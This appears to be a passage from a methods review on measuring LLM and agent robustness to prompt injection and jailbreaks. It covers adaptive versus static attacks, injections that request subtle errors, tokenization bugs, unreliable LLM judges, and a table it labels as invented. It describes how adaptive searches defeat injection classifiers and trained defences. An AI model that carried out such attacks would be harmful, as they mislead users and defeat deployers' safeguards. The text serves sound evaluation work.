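Suppose that a new version of an attack text raises the average score by 2 points, but random changes give individual scores a standard deviation of 10 points. Comparing one copy of each version identifies the better one only about 56 per cent of the time, so the search makes little progress. Averaging over 200 copies of each version raises this to about 98 per cent. Effective attack texts may exist in both cases, but the search now requires scoring 200 times as many copies. An evaluator who does not score more copies records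 a failed attack and may mistake it for robustness.

Evaluators can reduce this error by averaging over the randomness and raising the budget until attack success stops growing. A certificate would give a lower bound on robustness, but only if it covered the same system and attack. Chen and colleagues' certificates cover a detector's verdict when about two tokens are changed, whereas the 62 to 88 per cent figures are a model's refusal rates when 20 tokens are added. The true robustness against the 20 tokens could therefore be anywhere below the measured figures.

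### Attackers that learn from each attempt

He and colleagues call an adaptive attacker "defense-adaptive" if it knows the defence and "iterative-adaptive" if it learns from repeated queries. A static attack reuses prewritten text. *AutoPI* reports that Anthropic and Google replay a fixed set of attacks from a public competition in their model reports.

AutoDojo uses a language model that gets six attempts at improving each injection. The only feedback is whether each injection succeeded, and the model has no information about which defence is running. Even so, attack success against PIGuard, a classifier that screens text for injected instructions, rose from 0 to 28 per cent on GPT-4o-mini. On Gemini 2.5 Flash it rose only to 4.6 per cent. Nasr and colleagues reached 71 per cent against PIGuard with a search that also received the classifier's confidence score. Their set-up differed in other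 ways, so the extra information may not explain the whole difference.

Nasr and colleagues found a larger gap for Meta-SecAlign, a model trained to resist injections. Its developers had reported an attack success rate of 2 per cent on AgentDojo's static attacks, but an adaptive search reached 96 per cent. Automated searches also miss attacks that people find. On a selected subset of scenarios, the search succeeded in 69 per cent, while participants in a public competition collectively succeeded in all of them.

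An adaptive attack can be weaker than a static one. Ma and colleagues require AutoDojo's final injection to differ from every text it started with, so AutoDojo sometimes does worse than the static attack against weak defences. An evaluator should run both attacks and count a case as broken if either succeeds.

A large number of attacks can also be misleading if the attacks are too similar. He and colleagues trained agents on injections from two automated attackers, one of which had succeeded in 69 per cent of its training attempts and the other in 33 per cent. The agent trained against the more successful attacker was easier to break. The strongest of three new attacks succeeded against it 47.5 per cent of the time, compared with 27.5 per cent for the other agent. They attribute this partly to the attacker rewording one successful strategy many times. A test made up of 1,000 rewordings of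 one strategy would have the same lack of variety.

Their own training method, PIPETTE, rewards the attacker for finding new strategies. On AgentDojo, iterative-adaptive attacks against the resulting agents succeeded 0 to 10 per cent of the time across three models. That is much better than Meta-SecAlign's result under Nasr and colleagues' search. However, it is still only an upper bound on robustness, measured with attacks that the defence's designers chose, and Meta-SecAlign also looked strong until other researchers attacked it.

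### Different goals and different requests

Most injection tests instruct the agent to do something unrelated to the user's task. Gong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On Task, Off Track*, tested injections that called for nearly correct answers. If a user wants an announcement for a 10 a.m. workshop, the injection might instruct the agent to write the same announcement with the time changed to 11 a.m. They allowed three attempts per case and excluded errors the model also made without an injection.

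On language tasks, Meta-SecAlign-70B followed 3.2 per cent of injections with an unrelated fixed goal, 36.7 per cent of those that asked for a subtle error, and 18.4 per cent of those that added something harmful to a suitable answer. Every model faced the same unrefined attacks, so changing the goal was enough to raise the rate. The ranking of the seven models also changed with the goal. A tool like TimeBridge Pro resembles the last two kinds of injection more than an order to send money abroad, so a low score on standard injection tests is little evidence of how a model will handle such a tool.

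Attack success also depends on how much the user's request leaves open. Ma and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks on this basis. With PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, AutoDojo succeeded in 17.3 per cent of cases where the user had specified everything and in 54.2 per cent where the user had told the agent to follow whatever instructions a document contained. On a benchmark with only these two kinds of request, the attack success rate for the same agent would be 21 per cent if one request in ten were open and 36 per cent if half were.

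### Bugs in the attack code

Software errors can make a model look safer or weaker than it is. *AdversariaLLM* (2025) describes a toolkit that corrects several of these errors. Correcting how attack programs handle tokens raised attack success by up to 28 per cent on some models, with the same model weights, data and attack algorithm.

Many attack programs edit tokens directly, but a real attacker can only submit text, which the model's software then splits into tokens. Some token sequences cannot result from any text, so counting them as successful attacks overstates the danger. Older tools checked the added text in isolation and missed tokens that merge across its edges. In some runs, up to 15 per cent of the candidates that passed this check were impossible to submit. A misplaced space makes the danger look smaller than it is, as the mismatched tokens did in Chen and colleagues' test.

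Running several prompts at once can also change a model's answers. With standard code, Llama 3.1 8B gave the same output for a prompt in a batch as for that prompt alone in only 19 per cent of cases, even with random sampling turned off. Corrected code raised this to 71 per cent.

### Judges that fail on attacked outputs

Chen and colleagues count a response as a refusal if it contains one of a fixed list of phrases. Their attack success is the share of responses without such a phrase, so it may include nonsensical responses. Many other evaluations ask a language model whether the response is harmful.

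*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares four such judges with human labels on the outputs of attacked models. On data with equal numbers of harmful and harmless outputs, the judges did only slightly better than guessing. Their accuracy varied with the attack, the attacked model and the kind of harm. Combining several judges' verdicts did not solve the problem, because on some requests nearly all of them agreed on the wrong verdict.

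These results describe unusually hard cases. People labelled only outputs that another automated judge had flagged as harmful, and by the paper's counts, just 1,437 of those 6,642 outputs were actually harmful. Judges that rely on similar cues would tend to make the same mistakes on this selection, so their accuracy on all outputs is probably higher. The selection also leaves out every harmful output that the first judge missed.

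False alarms inflate an attack's measured success rate most when the attack makes many attempts. If a judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 1,000, an attack that produces 10,000 harmless responses gets about ten false successes. In one comparison in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, an attack that makes many attempts had the highest reported success rate but the lowest corrected rate. The correction multiplies the reported rate by the share of flagged outputs that are actually harmful, so it leaves out successes the judge missed. If a judge flags 40 per cent of cases and half of those are real successes, the corrected rate is 20 per cent. If 10 per cent of the unflagged cases are also real successes, the true rate is 26 per cent.

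*Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a survey, cites a finding that changing the prompt template alone can shift a judge's robustness to manipulation by up to 40 percentage points, so evaluators should publish the template along with the judge's name.

### A report for a tool-choosing pipeline

The table below presents the made-up test of 500 requests in a form that another evaluator could check. It also includes more invented results, including repeated clean runs and an audit of the judge.

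| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| System | Named versions of the retriever, selector and prompts; 300 tools; slate of ten |
| Threat model | Up to five added tools with any text; the attacker knows the defence and sees each choice, but cannot change the request or other tools |
| Attack effort | Four search programs, each with ten practice runs per request |
| Clean accuracy | 400 of 500 (80%); 380 of 500 (76%) correct four times in a row |
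| Accuracy under adaptive attack | 120 of 500 (24%) correct against all four attacks |
| Certified accuracy, tool selected | None of 500 |
| Certified presence on the slate | 310 of 500 (62%) for k = 5, by proof, without sampling |
| Sampling certificate | Average success of at least 20% against these four programs, with 95% confidence |
| Abstention rate | 10% of clean runs, 30% of attacked runs |
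| Sample count | 500 independent requests, 2,000 attacked runs |
| Judge error | In 200 attacked runs checked by people, 6 wrongly counted as correct and 2 as failures |

The clean score to compare with the 24 per cent is the one for four correct choices in a row.

The 62 per cent covers only the slate: a suitable tool was certain to be on it for 310 requests. The pipeline succeeded on only 120 requests in total (24 per cent), so at least 190 failures occurred after a slate containing a suitable tool had been formed.

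The trials in the sampling certificate are the 500 requests, not the 2,000 runs. The certificate would be invalid if the attack programs carried text over from one request to the next, as Chen and colleagues' attack does to save time.

Even a small error rate in the judge has a large effect on the 24 per cent accuracy under attack, because a request counts as a success only if all four of its runs are right. In the audit, the judge would have accepted about 90 of the 200 runs, and 6 of those were wrong. If the errors are independent, only about 91 of the 120 successes are real, and the accuracy under attack falls to about 18 per cent. Restoring runs that the judge wrongly rejected would add back only a few requests.
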